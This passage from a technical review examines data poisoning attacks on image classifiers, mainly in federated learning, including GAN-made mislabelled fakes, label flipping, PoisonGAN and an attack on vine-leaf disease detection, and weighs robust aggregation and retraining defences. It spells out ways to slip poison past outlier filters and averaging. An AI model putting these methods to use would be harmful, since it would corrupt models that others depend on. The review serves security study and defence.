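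A further test on all ten MNIST digits is less open to this objection and closer to an attack on a single class. Muñoz-González and colleagues used the generators they had trained on 3s and 5s at $\alpha = 0.1$ to poison a ten-digit classifier trained on 10,000 images. Fakes replaced 20% of the 5s, or 2% of the whole set. Recall on 3s fell by 5.8 percentage points, and the attack success rate, here the share of 3s that the classifier labelled "5", rose by 6.4 points. Most of the real 5s remained, so the fakes are the more likely cause.

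### Realism with and without a filter

Against a working filter, slightly realistic fakes did the most damage. Fakes made at $\alpha = 0$ were very damaging when they got through, but on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST the filter caught enough of them that $\alpha = 0.1$ was the better choice for an attacker. Increasing $\alpha$ further made the fakes more realistic but mostly reduced the damage.

On MNIST, the outlier filter removed a smaller share of the fakes than of the real images whenever $\alpha$ was 0.1 or more. Muñoz-González and colleagues explain that the generator concentrates on the common shapes of a digit. The filter discards unusual images, and some of the real digits were more unusual than the fakes.

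When the filter was ineffective, realistic fakes did less damage. This was clearest on CIFAR-10, where the pictures varied too much for the filter to recognise outliers. The most damaging fakes there came from $\alpha = 0$ and looked like noise, with no features of cars or trucks. Similarly, Ramirez and colleagues report that flipping the labels of existing images lowered accuracy more than pGAN did, but only when there was no defence, because label flipping is not designed to avoid detection.

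Most of this agrees with the flipping condition, under which fakes must outnumber the real victim-class images in a neighbourhood to change predictions there. A real 3 relabelled "5" lies among the 3s. An ambiguous digit from pGAN lies between the two classes, where it can influence only the less typical 3s. A realistic 5 lies among the 5s and changes very little.

The damage also stayed within the limit that the condition sets. The two-digit test at 30% poison had 300 fakes and 500 real 3s. Ideally placed fakes could have flipped almost 60% of the 3s and added nearly 30 points to the overall error, but the error rose by about 7 points. The ten-digit test had about 200 fakes and roughly 1,000 real 3s, so the limit was about 20 points of recall, and the loss was 5.8 points. In both tests the damage was well under half of the limit, partly because the discriminator pulled the fakes away from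 the victim class.

The results with noise images on CIFAR-10 are harder to explain, because Rolnick and colleagues found noise harmless on the same dataset. But they kept all the real images, whereas the pGAN tests removed real trucks to make room for the noise. Removing the trucks could have caused errors by itself. The noise may also have resembled real vehicles in the network's internal representation, even though it didn't look like them to a person. The published error rates don't show which explanation is right.

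Training set size mattered too, as it had in Rolnick and colleagues' experiments. With the poison rate fixed at 20%, the gap in error between poisoned and clean MNIST classifiers narrowed as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 images. So the results from 1,000 images probably overstate how much pGAN would harm a classifier trained on a large set.

### What the attacker must know

In the main threat model, the attacker knows the training data, the type of classifier and the loss function, and controls the labels of the poison. Muñoz-González and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic in most practical cases and treat it as a worst case. They suggest that an attacker who knows less could train pGAN against a substitute classifier and rely on the poison to work on the real one. The ten-digit test is modest evidence for this, because the generators were trained against a classifier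 that distinguished only two digits. It was not a hard test, though, because both classifiers were simple networks for the same kind of image.

The images were also tiny. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and a CIFAR-10 picture is only slightly larger. Muñoz-González and colleagues mention that pGAN, like other GANs, can be difficult to train and is prone to mode collapse. These problems tend to get worse with larger and more varied images.

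Later methods returned to the two-level problem with faster algorithms. Lu and colleagues trained a network to produce the poison, as Yang and colleagues had done, but adjusted the network according to the classifier's loss on validation images. Their method could produce tens of thousands of poison points in one pass and ran at least ten times faster than earlier attacks. They aimed to lower overall accuracy rather than target a particular class.

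### Damage to one chosen class

In *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2022), Zhao and Lao explicitly aimed to make the classifier fail on one victim class while keeping its accuracy on the others. They altered real pictures rather than generating new ones.

They changed the pixels of victim-class images to raise the classifier's score for the true class and lower its score for the false one, then attached the false label. They reasoned that an image with only the features of its true class would shift the decision boundary furthest. To protect the other classes, they added correctly labelled images of those classes, altered to make their own features stronger.

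A test of pGAN on CIFAR-10 used "truck" as the victim class and "airplane" as the false label. An already trained classifier was retrained on 1,000 images, half of them poison. The poison contained equal numbers from all ten classes, so only about 50 images carried the false label.

| Poison | Loss of recall on trucks | Largest loss on another class |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images, all labels flipped | 18.4 points | 32.7 points |
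| Unaltered images, only truck labels flipped | 8.0 points | 2.7 points |
| Altered images, only truck labels false | 51.1 points | 5.3 points |

Flipping every label damaged some of the other classes more than trucks. Flipping only the truck labels mainly affected trucks but did little damage. Altering the images as well made the damage to trucks more than six times as large, with little effect on other classes. On ImageNet, 100 poison images among 1,000 clean ones reduced the victim class's recall by 62 points, but the side effects on other classes were harder to control.

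pGAN and this attack move images in opposite directions. pGAN's discriminator pulls the poison towards the class on the label, to get it past a filter. Zhao and Lao pushed theirs further into the victim class, where the flipping condition says that false labels matter most. They gained a good deal of damage, but a clear truck labelled "airplane" is also an obvious error to anyone who looks at it. They did not report a test against a filter. The results also come from brief retraining of a finished classifier on a small set, so the same share of poison might do less in training from scratch.

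Zhao and Lao also used a GAN to make poison with correct-looking labels in *CLPA* (2022). They had observed that some ordinary images that a classifier naturally gets wrong behave like poison, so they trained a generator to produce more such images and tested it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The images looked plausible to people and passed a filter that uses singular value decomposition to look for unusual directions in the data.

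In their 2025 survey of data poisoning, Zhao and colleagues group Yang's autoencoder, pGAN and the vine-leaf attack as "generative attacks". They describe these as needing less computation than two-level optimisation and being much harder to detect, but usually depending on knowledge of the target model. The claim about computation is well supported. The evidence on detection is mixed, since Yang and colleagues could detect their own poison from its loss, and pGAN's success depended on the setting and the filter. Knowledge of the model matters when the generator trains against a classifier, as in Yang's attack and pGAN, but an attacker who trains an ordinary GAN on pictures of one class and then mislabels its output needs no access to the classifier.

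## Flipped labels on real images, and what added fakes change

An attacker who already has photographs of the victim class can change their labels and doesn't need an image generator. Relabelling takes less work than training a GAN, and no generated image can resemble the class more closely than a real one. Training a GAN makes sense only if its images add to the damage that relabelling does, or if the attacker has no images of the class to relabel. Researchers have measured plain label flipping in federated learning fairly well, but there is much less evidence on what fakes add to it.

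### Dogs relabelled as cats

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues ran an experiment that several later papers use as a reference. They divided the training images of CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST evenly and at random among 50 clients. In each of 200 rounds, the server picked five clients, each trained a model for one pass through its own images, and the server averaged the five models. Malicious clients followed the same procedure, except that they relabelled all their images of one class as another. They needed no special software or knowledge of the network.

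The images were spread evenly across clients, so the share of malicious clients roughly equals the share of victim-class images with the false label. The table shows how many percentage points of recall the victim class lost, averaged over ten runs.

| Malicious clients | Dogs labelled "cat" | Shirts labelled "T-shirt" | Trousers labelled "dress" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| 4% | 3.2 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
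| 10% | 7.9 | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 25.4 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 30% | 49.5 | 19.9 | 40.3 |
| 40% | 69.2 | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| 50% | 69.2 | 43.4 | 42.0 |

The classifier recognised about 69% of dogs without an attack and none with 40% malicious clients, yet overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs make up a tenth of the test images, so losing every dog should have lowered overall accuracy by 6.9 points. The other classes must therefore have added back about three points between them. Most of that gain probably came from cats, because a classifier that answers "cat" more readily also gets right some cats that it used to mistake for dogs. This fits a breakdown for 10% malicious clients, in which recall fell by 6.1 points for dogs, rose by 3.0 for cats, and barely changed for the other eight classes. Overall accuracy can thus understate the damage to a class even more than averaging alone would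 suggest.

The results at small shares are imprecise. For dogs at 10%, Tolpegin and colleagues report a loss of 7.9 points in one table and 6.1 in another. For coats relabelled as shirts at 4%, they report 7 points in one place and about 10 in another.

The dogs lost most of their recall well before half of them were mislabelled. The flipping condition puts the limit at half for a class that resembles no other, but cats and dogs look alike in such small pictures. If 30% of dogs are labelled "cat", an ideal classifier misses every dog to which it would otherwise have given less than a 71% probability of being a dog. At 40%, the threshold rises to 83%. Trousers look less like dresses than dogs look like cats, and their recall loss stayed near two points up to a mislabelled share of 20%, then jumped to 40 points.

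Chance also affected the results. With 30% of clients malicious, a random draw of five contains a majority of attackers about 15% of the time, and the model from such a round could be much worse than one would expect from a 30% share. In their standard setting, with 10% of clients malicious, Tolpegin and colleagues found that final recall on dogs was 57.5% when at least one attacker took part in the last round and 73.1% when none did. For coats, the figures were 51.5% and 89.6%. Given these differences, the complete loss of dogs with 40% of clients malicious is a little surprising, since about a third of last rounds at that share would include at most one attacker. Damage from earlier rounds may have carried over.

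When the attackers took part only in the first 75 rounds, the model recovered soon after they stopped and usually ended with about the same recall as an unpoisoned one. When they took part only after round 75, recall fluctuated with the number of attackers in each round. A difference of three or four attackers between consecutive rounds could change recall by 40 to 60 points.

Tolpegin and colleagues also tested whether similar classes are easier to flip. Their unpoisoned classifier misclassified 200 test dogs as cats but only 16 airplanes as birds. Yet airplanes relabelled as birds lost slightly more recall than dogs relabelled as cats when 10% of clients were malicious (10.2 points) and when 40% were (73 points). They concluded that confusion between classes before an attack doesn't necessarily predict how well the attack will work, much as the pGAN tests on digits and shoes had suggested.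 However, the dogs had less recall to lose. With 30% malicious clients, dogs lost 72% of their original recall, while airplanes, which started at about 82% recall, lost roughly 59% of theirs. Similarity may therefore matter more than the losses in points suggest.

### Circles relabelled as donuts

*Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) describes a more recent experiment in which a similar share of false labels had almost no effect. Perifanis and Pavlidis prepared it for a summer school on federated learning held in October 2026, using ten classes from Quick, Draw!, a collection of doodles from an online game. They started with a network pretrained on ImageNet rather than training one from scratch, and trained it centrally on 40,000 correctly labelled sketches, which brought it to 97.5% accuracy. Ten clients then continued the training for 50 rounds, adjusting only the last layer,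 about 1.3% of the network's parameters. This setup is closer to how many companies would use federated learning today.

Malicious clients relabelled all their circles as donuts. The clients held very different mixtures of classes, so the number of attackers is a poor indicator of how many circles they controlled.

| Malicious clients | Circles relabelled | Attack success rate | Overall accuracy |
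|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0.60% | 97.62% |
| 1 of 10 | 2.2% | 0.60% | 97.64% |
| 5 of 10 | 21.4% | 0.60% | 97.68% |
| 3 of 10 | 64.3% | 12.60% | 96.48% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 97.80% | 87.92% |

Even without an attack, the classifier mistook three of the 500 test circles for donuts, a background rate of 0.60%. Five malicious clients with half of the weight in the average did not increase that number. Three other malicious clients did, because they happened to hold most of the circles. A poison rate based on the number of malicious clients would have ranked these two cases in the wrong order.

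The explanation from Perifanis and Pavlidis is much the same here as for the flipping condition. When clients train only the last layer, the averaged model comes close to one trained on all their data pooled together, and the pooled data favours "donut" for circles only if most circles carry that label. But an ideal classifier trained on the pooled data would have flipped nearly all circles at 64.3%, while this one flipped about an eighth. The rate was still rising slowly at the end, from 11.8% in round 40 to 12.6% in round 50.

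Several aspects of the set-up probably protected the circles. The network had already been trained on about 4,000 correctly labelled ones, and the clients could not change the features it had learned from them. That training included 403 of the 500 test circles. The clients' sketches were also unusual, because Perifanis and Pavlidis gave the clients the drawings that were hardest for the starting model. An oddly drawn circle labelled "donut" may have little effect on how the network classifies an ordinary one.

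Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each setting once and tested nothing between 21% and 64% or between 64% and 100%. Their experiment is good evidence that a fifth of the circles was too few in this system, but weak evidence about where the threshold lies.

At a share of about 20%, dogs lost 25 points of recall, trousers lost two, and circles lost nothing measurable. Circles and trousers were easy to recognise before the attack, while dogs were not. The circle experiment also started from an accurate model, and its server used all ten clients in every round, so the mix of clients never varied by chance. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these factors mattered most.

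### Does averaging dilute the poison?

Nguyen and colleagues contrast the many reports of successful attacks with the argument that averaging dilutes mislabelled data. That argument comes from *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018). Bhagoji and colleagues trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST with ten clients, one of them malicious. The malicious client tried to make the shared model classify one particular image of a sandal as a sneaker. It added copies of that image, either exact or with a little random noise, to its own training data with the label "sneaker". Even 1,000 copies had no effect on the shared model. Bhagoji and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 50 mislabelled examples were enough for this kind of attack in ordinary training.

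They attribute this to the server scaling each update down before adding it to the others. With ten equal clients, the attacker's change to the model shrinks to a tenth, while the nine honest clients train the model to recognise sandals. When the attacker trained only on the chosen picture and multiplied the update by ten before sending it, the attack succeeded within a few rounds. This is model poisoning, which requires control over the update and not just the data. Multiplying an update from poisoned data worked less well, because it also magnified everything else the client had learned and disturbed the shared model.

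This result is narrower than Nguyen and colleagues' use of it suggests, because it concerns one attacker, one dataset and one picture. A single picture is a hard target for this method, since the network has to learn an exception for one sandal while still recognising the others. Relabelling a whole class requires a broader but simpler change, and every malicious client pushes the network towards it. Tolpegin and colleagues' attackers also had more weight when they took part, since one attacker among five supplied a fifth of the average rather than a tenth. Averaging may have weakened the poison but did not remove it, as recall for dogs still fell by six to eight points with 10% of clients malicious.

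The success of the poison seems to depend at least as much on how many honest images contradict it as on how many honest clients share the average. In the sketch experiment, Perifanis and Pavlidis also tested a backdoor, in which the malicious clients added a small white pattern to a fifth of their sketches and labelled them "donut". With three malicious clients, 843 such sketches, or 7% of all the training images, led the classifier to label 21.9% of the other test sketches as donuts when they carried the pattern. When the same three clients relabelled 888 circles, nearly two thirds of all the circles, they flipped 12.6% of test circles. With five malicious clients, the backdoor reached 31.3% and the relabelled circles had no effect, although the backdoor involved about four times as many images in that case. Averaging reduced both kinds of poison by the same factor. The difference is that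 honest clients had plenty of circles labelled "circle" but no images with the white pattern.

*A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar pattern in attacks on rare, atypical images. These attacks worked best when the attacker held most of the images of that kind. As honest clients held more of those images, their updates erased the effect.

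### Relabelled images and added ones

A client can relabel only the images it has. In the sketch experiment, the single malicious client held just 31 of the 1,381 circles used for training, so relabelling all of them hardly changed the balance of labels. A client with no circles could not have flipped any. A generator removes this limit by producing fakes that the attacker can mislabel, which would help if correctly labelled images of the victim class are the main obstacle to the attack.

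Adding a mislabelled fake has less effect than relabelling a real image, because relabelling also removes a correct label. In a class of 1,000 real images, an attacker has to relabel 501 before false labels form a majority. Reaching a majority by adding mislabelled fakes would take 1,001, even if they were perfect copies of real images.

If the client with 31 circles relabelled them, the other clients would still have 1,350 correctly labelled circles. It would need about 1,320 convincing fakes to outnumber those, more than its entire dataset of roughly 1,200 sketches. Even that might not be enough, since little happened when 64% of the circles had false labels. A class that is rare among honest clients would be an easier target.

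### PoisonGAN: copying images the attacker has never seen

An attacker needs real images of a class to train an ordinary GAN to imitate it, but a malicious client may have none. The PoisonGAN attack works without them by using the shared model, which has learned about the class from other clients' images.

The idea first appeared in *Poisoning attack in federated learning using generative adversarial nets* (2019), and *PoisonGAN* (2021) developed it further. Both papers are closed access, but their abstracts and the accounts in later papers explain the method in outline. In the description by Xie and colleagues, it has three steps:

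1. The attacker joins as a normal client and receives the shared model, which takes the place of the GAN's discriminator.
2. The attacker trains a generator until the shared model classifies its images as the victim class.
3. The attacker gives these images the false label and trains on them, so that the client's next update carries the poison.

The attacker has no real images for comparison, so the generator learns only what the shared model recognises as, say, a dog. *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes the discriminator slightly differently, as a network that starts from the shared model's parameters. In both versions, the attacker learns about other clients' images only through those parameters.

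The fakes may not look convincing to a person, but they only need to be close to real dogs in the network's internal description, which is roughly what the generator trains for. That description changes from round to round, so fakes that were once close to real dogs may drift away later. According to the abstract of the 2021 paper, the attack regenerates its samples from the shared model as the server updates it, which should help keep them close.

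The fakes may cover only a small part of the class. The 2019 abstract describes the generated images as imitations of "prototypical samples". In a separate test, Perifanis and Pavlidis tried to reconstruct five private sketches from a client's update to the last layer. They got a plain triangle and a neat five-pointed star, although the private triangle was a diagonal stroke. Their method started from public sketches of each class, which favours typical shapes, so this is only a hint about what a GAN would produce. If PoisonGAN's images are similarly typical, they could flip many ordinary images of the class without affecting unusual ones.

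The attacker must also wait until the shared model recognises the victim class reasonably well. In the first rounds, the model's parameters are close to random, and a generator trained against it would not produce anything like a dog. Tolpegin and colleagues' results suggest that the attacker loses little by waiting, since the model recovered from early poisoning anyway. A system like the one for sketches would involve no wait, because the clients start with a model that is already accurate.

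The damage the fakes do is harder to judge. The 2019 abstract reports more than 80% accuracy on both the "poisoning tasks" and the main task, which presumably means that the shared model usually gave the answers the attacker wanted and still did its normal job. But the attacker also scaled up the poisoned updates before sending them, the same kind of step Bhagoji and colleagues had used to overcome averaging, so the figure reflects the attacker's control over the updates as well as the fakes. The 2021 paper tested the fakes with label flipping and backdoors, and its abstract describes both as effective but gives no numbers.

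### Flipping with and without fakes

Sun and colleagues compared label flipping with and without PoisonGAN's images, as baselines for their own attack, VagueGAN. The server picked ten of 60 clients in each of 200 rounds. Malicious clients relabelled every image of class 6 as class 0, so in CIFAR-10 they labelled frogs "airplane". In the version with PoisonGAN, these clients first enlarged their datasets by 10% with its images and then flipped the labels. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, which have 100 classes each, the flipping apparently covered ten classes instead of one.

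The table gives overall accuracy with 30% of clients malicious, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | Spread of data | No attack | Flipping only | Flipping and fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | even | 98.73% | 98.11% | 98.04% |
| MNIST | uneven | 98.39% | 97.59% | 97.44% |
| Fashion-MNIST | even | 87.97% | 85.48% | 85.09% |
| Fashion-MNIST | uneven | 87.25% | 84.36% | 84.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | even | 76.28% | 72.85% | 72.66% |
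| CIFAR-10 | uneven | 73.61% | 68.78% | 68.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | even | 55.71% | 46.68% | 46.93% |
| CIFAR-100 | uneven | 53.43% | 41.39% | 40.03% |
| Mini-ImageNet | even | 49.25% | 42.01% | 41.40% |
| Mini-ImageNet | uneven | 42.94% | 31.83% | 30.42% |

On CIFAR-10 with evenly spread data, flipping labels lowered accuracy by 3.43 points, and adding fakes lowered it by another 0.19. Sun and colleagues don't report how much the ten runs varied, so a difference this small could be chance. But accuracy was lower with the fakes in 38 of their 40 comparisons, which include tests with smaller shares of malicious clients. So the fakes probably did some extra harm, but usually much less than the flipping.

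The effect on frogs may have been larger than the 0.19-point drop in overall accuracy. On a test set of 10,000 images, 0.19 points is 19 images. If all 19 were frogs, recall on frogs fell by a further 1.9 points. But recall on airplanes may also have risen, as recall on cats did when Tolpegin and colleagues relabelled dogs. A further loss of five points on frogs and a gain of three on airplanes would lower overall accuracy by only 0.2 points. The attack success rate could also have risen without any change in accuracy, if the classifier labelled as airplanes some frogs that it had previously taken for deer. Sun and colleagues reported neither class recall nor the attack success rate.

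The difference could also be small because few of the fakes carried a false label. Each client had about 833 CIFAR-10 images, including some 83 frogs, so adding 10% meant about 83 fakes. Sun and colleagues don't say which classes these showed. If they were spread over all ten classes, only about eight per client were frogs, and the share of frogs with the false label rose from 30% to 32%. The other fakes would have had correct labels and might have improved the classifier a little. If all the fakes were frogs, the share would have risen to 46%, and one would expect a much clearer effect, because losses grew steeply in this range in Tolpegin and colleagues' tests. The results look more consistent with fakes spread over all ten classes.

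The fakes did not hide the attack either. In a Fashion-MNIST test with 20 clients, six of them malicious, a filter based on Tolpegin and colleagues' method for spotting unusual updates caught an average of 5.3 malicious clients when they only flipped labels and 5.5 when they also used fakes.

Most importantly, the comparison provides little evidence about the situation PoisonGAN was designed for. When data was spread evenly, every malicious client already had real frogs to relabel, so it had little need for fakes. When data was uneven, some of these clients may have had few images of the victim classes, and the largest differences occurred there, with the fakes lowering accuracy on Mini-ImageNet by up to 2.1 points more than flipping alone. On the three ten-class datasets, however, uneven data made no consistent difference. A more direct test would remove all real images of the victim class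 from the malicious clients, vary the number of fakes, and measure recall on that class.

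## Vine leaves: diseased images labelled healthy, 2023

In Sun and colleagues' comparison, most of the false labels were on real images, so the effect of the fakes was hard to see. The vine-leaf attack of Psychogyios and colleagues avoids this problem because the attacker puts false labels only on GAN-generated images. This makes it the clearest published case of poisoning with mislabelled fakes, although the paper omits several details needed to explain its results.

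### The leaves and the attacker

The images come from PlantVillage, a public collection of leaf photographs. Psychogyios and colleagues used its four grapevine classes and shrank the pictures to 128 by 128 pixels.

| Class | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Esca (black measles) | 1,383 | 30% |
| Black rot | 1,180 | 25% |
| Leaf blight | 1,076 | 23% |
| Healthy | 1,000 | 22% |

They used an enlarged version of the collection. Arun Pandian and Gopal (2019), in *Identification of Plant Leaf Diseases Using a 9-layer Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, had expanded it to 61,486 images by adding flipped, rotated, rescaled, recoloured or noisy copies. *Using transfer learning-based plant disease classification and detection for sustainable agriculture* lists the same numbers for the three grapevine diseases but only 423 healthy grapevine leaves, so more than half of the 1,000 healthy images are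 probably altered copies of the others. If copies of training leaves were in the test set, the classifier would have looked better on healthy leaves than it was. The leaf-blight images, which matter most here, don't seem to have this problem.

Each client held a similar number of images, with all four classes in roughly the usual proportions. One attacker controlled 30% of the clients. Psychogyios and colleagues don't say how many clients there were. Their introduction mentions tests with different numbers of clients, but their results don't include any.

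The attacker can pool the images of all the malicious clients and add new ones, but cannot alter the existing images, change the training program or see the honest clients' data, and doesn't know how the server combines updates. Psychogyios and colleagues rule out altering images because a client's dataset may be protected, or changes to it could expose the attacker. They also limit the number of added images, because training would take noticeably longer if a malicious client's dataset were much larger than an honest client's.

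Unlike PoisonGAN, this attack can start in the first round because the attacker trains the GAN on real leaves. Starting earlier probably helps the attacker little on its own.

### Training a GAN on about 300 leaves

The malicious clients held about 323 leaf-blight images between them, or fewer if some of the 1,076 went into a test set. A GAN's discriminator can memorise a set this small and then reject any image outside it, which gives the generator little information about how to improve. *Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training* (2020) identifies this memorisation as the main reason GANs do badly with little data.

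To counter it, Psychogyios and colleagues placed a layer in front of the discriminator that randomly flips, rotates, zooms and shifts each image, so the discriminator rarely receives the same picture twice. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) explains why such a layer has to process fakes as well as real images. If it changed only the real images, the generator would learn to imitate the changed versions, such as leaves partly out of the frame. *Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training* used the same kind of augmentation to get convincing pictures from only 100 images, so 300 leaves are few but may be enough.

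The other danger was mode collapse. Psychogyios and colleagues used a remedy called DRAGAN, from Kodali, Abernethy and colleagues (2017), in *On Convergence and Stability of GANs*. Kodali's group suspected that collapse happens when a GAN reaches a bad local equilibrium, a state in which neither network can improve through small changes even though the generator's output is poor. In small experiments on MNIST, they noticed that the discriminator's score often changed very steeply around some real images when a GAN collapsed. A steep slope draws many different random inputs towards the same output. They therefore added a penalty to the discriminator's loss:

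$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\delta}\left[\left(\|\nabla_x D(x+\delta)\| - k\right)^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is a real image, $\delta$ is a little random noise, and $\nabla_x D$ measures how quickly the discriminator's score changes as the pixels change. The penalty is smallest when the slope near real images equals a moderate value $k$. Kodali and colleagues found that pushing the slope towards zero was risky, because the discriminator could give a real image and a noisy version of it the same score. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and was apparently 10 for the vine-leaf GAN.

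Psychogyios and colleagues chose DRAGAN because it gave more realistic leaves and a lower FID, though they don't report the FID without it. The rest of the loss is unclear, because they write that both networks used binary cross-entropy, the usual choice for telling two classes apart, but also that the GAN used the Wasserstein distance, which is a different objective.

### Is an FID of 160 realistic?

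The GAN's FID fell from close to 500 after 5 passes through the leaf-blight images to about 160 after 80. Psychogyios and colleagues also judged the pictures by eye and concluded that the final images were realistic and very similar to the originals.

A score of 160 is poor compared with those of other leaf generators. *Dual discriminator GAN-based synthetic crop disease image generation* compares seven generators on seven other PlantVillage classes, covering apple, corn, potato and pepper leaves. Their scores ranged from 47 to 194, and only three of the 49 were worse than 160.

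However, the number of images could explain much of the gap. In *M3-Score*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026) measured the FID of one generator of brain scans with different numbers of images. The FID averaged 169.5 with 25 images, 112.0 with 100 and 67.3 with 500. Psychogyios and colleagues don't say how many leaves they used. A score of 160 could be respectable if they compared a few dozen fakes with a few dozen real leaves, but it probably isn't if they used several hundred of each.

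A reader also can't correct the score by subtracting a standard amount. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) shows that the error from small samples differs between generators. Two GANs with the same design, trained separately, swapped places in the ranking as the number of images changed. Averaging repeated measurements wouldn't help much, because the error is mostly a consistent shift rather than random scatter. According to *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, this shift can grow with the square of the number of features (2,048 for FID) but shrinks only in proportion to the number of images.

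Psychogyios and colleagues could have settled much of this by splitting the real leaf-blight images in half and measuring the FID between the halves, which would have shown roughly what a nearly perfect generator would score at the same sample size. Without that baseline, the fall in FID from 500 to 160 is good evidence that the GAN improved, if the number of images stayed the same, but weak evidence that the final leaves were realistic.

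The score also doesn't show whether the generated leaf images were blurry or too alike. Nishankar and colleagues found that their generated brain scans were individually plausible but lacked variety, as only 38% of the real scans had a similar generated image. Lack of variety is the less serious fault for an attacker, because fakes that are too alike can still make the classifier mislabel part of a class.

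### Blighted leaves classified as healthy

In the targeted attack, the attacker trained the GAN only on images of leaf blight, labelled the generated images "healthy" and distributed them among the malicious clients, which also kept their correctly labelled images. In each of 50 federated rounds, every client trained a small convolutional network for two passes through its data.

Without an attack, the shared model classified 2.5% of real leaf-blight images as healthy. With the attack and plain averaging, it classified 58% as healthy. The abstract gives 56% without explaining the difference. Results for the other classes stayed about the same. The 58% is an attack success rate, so recall on leaf blight was at most 42%.

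This would be a serious failure in a vineyard. If leaves occurred in the same proportions as in the dataset, 38% of those the model called healthy would have leaf blight, assuming it recognised every healthy leaf and didn't call leaves with any other disease healthy.

Psychogyios and colleagues call the attack stealthy, partly because the other classes were unaffected. But leaf blight makes up 23% of the images, so a rise of 55.5 points in its error rate should lower overall accuracy by about 13 points. A developer who knew what accuracy to expect would probably notice that drop.

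Tolpegin and colleagues did similar damage by relabelling real images, with the same share of malicious clients. Recall on their targeted classes fell by 20 to 50 points, depending on the pair of classes. The comparison is rough, because the datasets, networks and numbers of classes all differ. Still, leaf blight and healthy leaves were easy to tell apart before the attack, and easy pairs had generally been more resistant in the earlier experiments.

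### Random labels on fakes of every class

Psychogyios and colleagues also tested an untargeted attack, in which they trained the GAN on all four classes and gave each fake image a random label. With plain averaging, overall accuracy fell by about 25 to 30 points, although the figure in the abstract is "up to 25%".

This result is more surprising than the targeted one. If the labels are random, the right label is still the most common one for each class, so an ideal classifier would lose no accuracy no matter how many fakes the attacker added. Rolnick and colleagues' networks came close to this ideal.

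Memorisation doesn't easily explain the loss either. Suppose a network learned the label of every training image, right or wrong, and gave test images labels in the same proportions. It would lose 25 points only if a third of all the training images were fakes. The malicious clients would have to add about 2,300 fakes, making their datasets more than two and a half times as large, which the limit on additions seems to rule out.

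The most likely explanation is that the classifier was weak to begin with. For the first seven rounds it labelled every image as the most common class, and even without an attack it often mistook black rot for Esca. A network that has trouble learning from clean data may learn even less when some labels are random, although a better network would still learn. Psychogyios and colleagues could have tested this by attacking a network pretrained on ImageNet, since such networks usually classify nearly all PlantVillage images correctly.

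### Why median, trimmed mean and Krum barely helped

They repeated both attacks with three kinds of robust aggregation. For the trimmed mean, they gave the server the number of malicious clients, information a real server would not have.

| Server's rule | Blight classified as healthy | Accuracy regained under random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58% | – |
| Median | about 51% | about 5 points |
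| Trimmed mean | about 51% | about 5 points |
| Krum | about 51% | about 7 points |

The median and the trimmed mean limit how far malicious clients can move a parameter, but malicious clients can still move it. Suppose ten clients each report a value for one parameter, and the three highest come from malicious clients. The median of the honest values is the fourth-lowest value. The median of all ten is higher, halfway between the fifth and sixth, though still within the honest range. A trimmed mean that drops three values from each end averages the fourth to seventh, which are the upper four of the seven honest values. Small shifts like these in many parameters can add up to a large change in the model's output.

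Psychogyios and colleagues similarly suggest that the rules treat each parameter separately and so catch only a few of the poisoned ones. That can't explain Krum's failure, because Krum accepts or rejects whole updates, as they point out. If Krum had nearly always kept an honest client's update, the model would have learned almost entirely from correct labels, and the error rate should have been close to 2.5%. So Krum must often have picked a malicious client. The number of attackers doesn't explain this, since a 30% share is within Krum's formal limit if there are ten or more clients.

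One possible cause is that the malicious clients' updates were closer together than the honest clients' updates, because the malicious clients all trained on fakes from the same generator. Krum favours updates that are close to one another. The malicious clients also trained on their original, correctly labelled images, which would have kept their updates near the honest ones.

The only run without an attack used plain averaging, so it does not show how Krum or the median would perform without an attacker. Either rule might have reduced accuracy anyway, because Krum learns from one client per round and the median discards a lot of information. This could account for part of the accuracy that the rules failed to regain in the random-label attack. The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. If the attack lowered accuracy by 25 to 30 points and the rules regained 5 to 7, the models should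 have remained 18 to 25 points below the unattacked one, but the reported gap is 5 to 20. The figures may come from different training rounds.

### Retraining on clean images

Psychogyios and colleagues proposed their own defence. After the clients finish, the server trains the shared model for five more rounds on a small set of correctly labelled images. They tested it with plain averaging.

It undid the targeted attack, so the model no longer misclassified leaf blight as healthy. Results for the other classes did not change. This fits Tolpegin and colleagues' finding that poisoned models recover soon after the attackers stop. The attack had probably changed only the label the network gave blighted leaves, leaving it able to distinguish them from healthy ones, so a few rounds of training with correct labels could reverse the change.

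The results for the random-label attack contradict each other. Psychogyios and colleagues report that the attack lowered accuracy by 25 to 30 points. They also report 50% accuracy without the defence and 62% with it, and state that the defence restored the accuracy of an unattacked model. If a drop of 25 to 30 points left accuracy at 50%, the unattacked model must have been at 75% to 80%, and the defence recovered less than half of the loss. If the unattacked accuracy was 62%, the attack lowered accuracy by only 12 points. Both statements could be true only if the figures came from different runs, rounds or test images, and the paper doesn't mention any such difference.

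On the more cautious reading, retraining regained 12 points, compared with 7 for Krum, which is useful but well short of a full recovery. Random labels may have done more lasting damage than the targeted attack because they interfered with learning about all four classes, although longer training on clean data might have repaired it.

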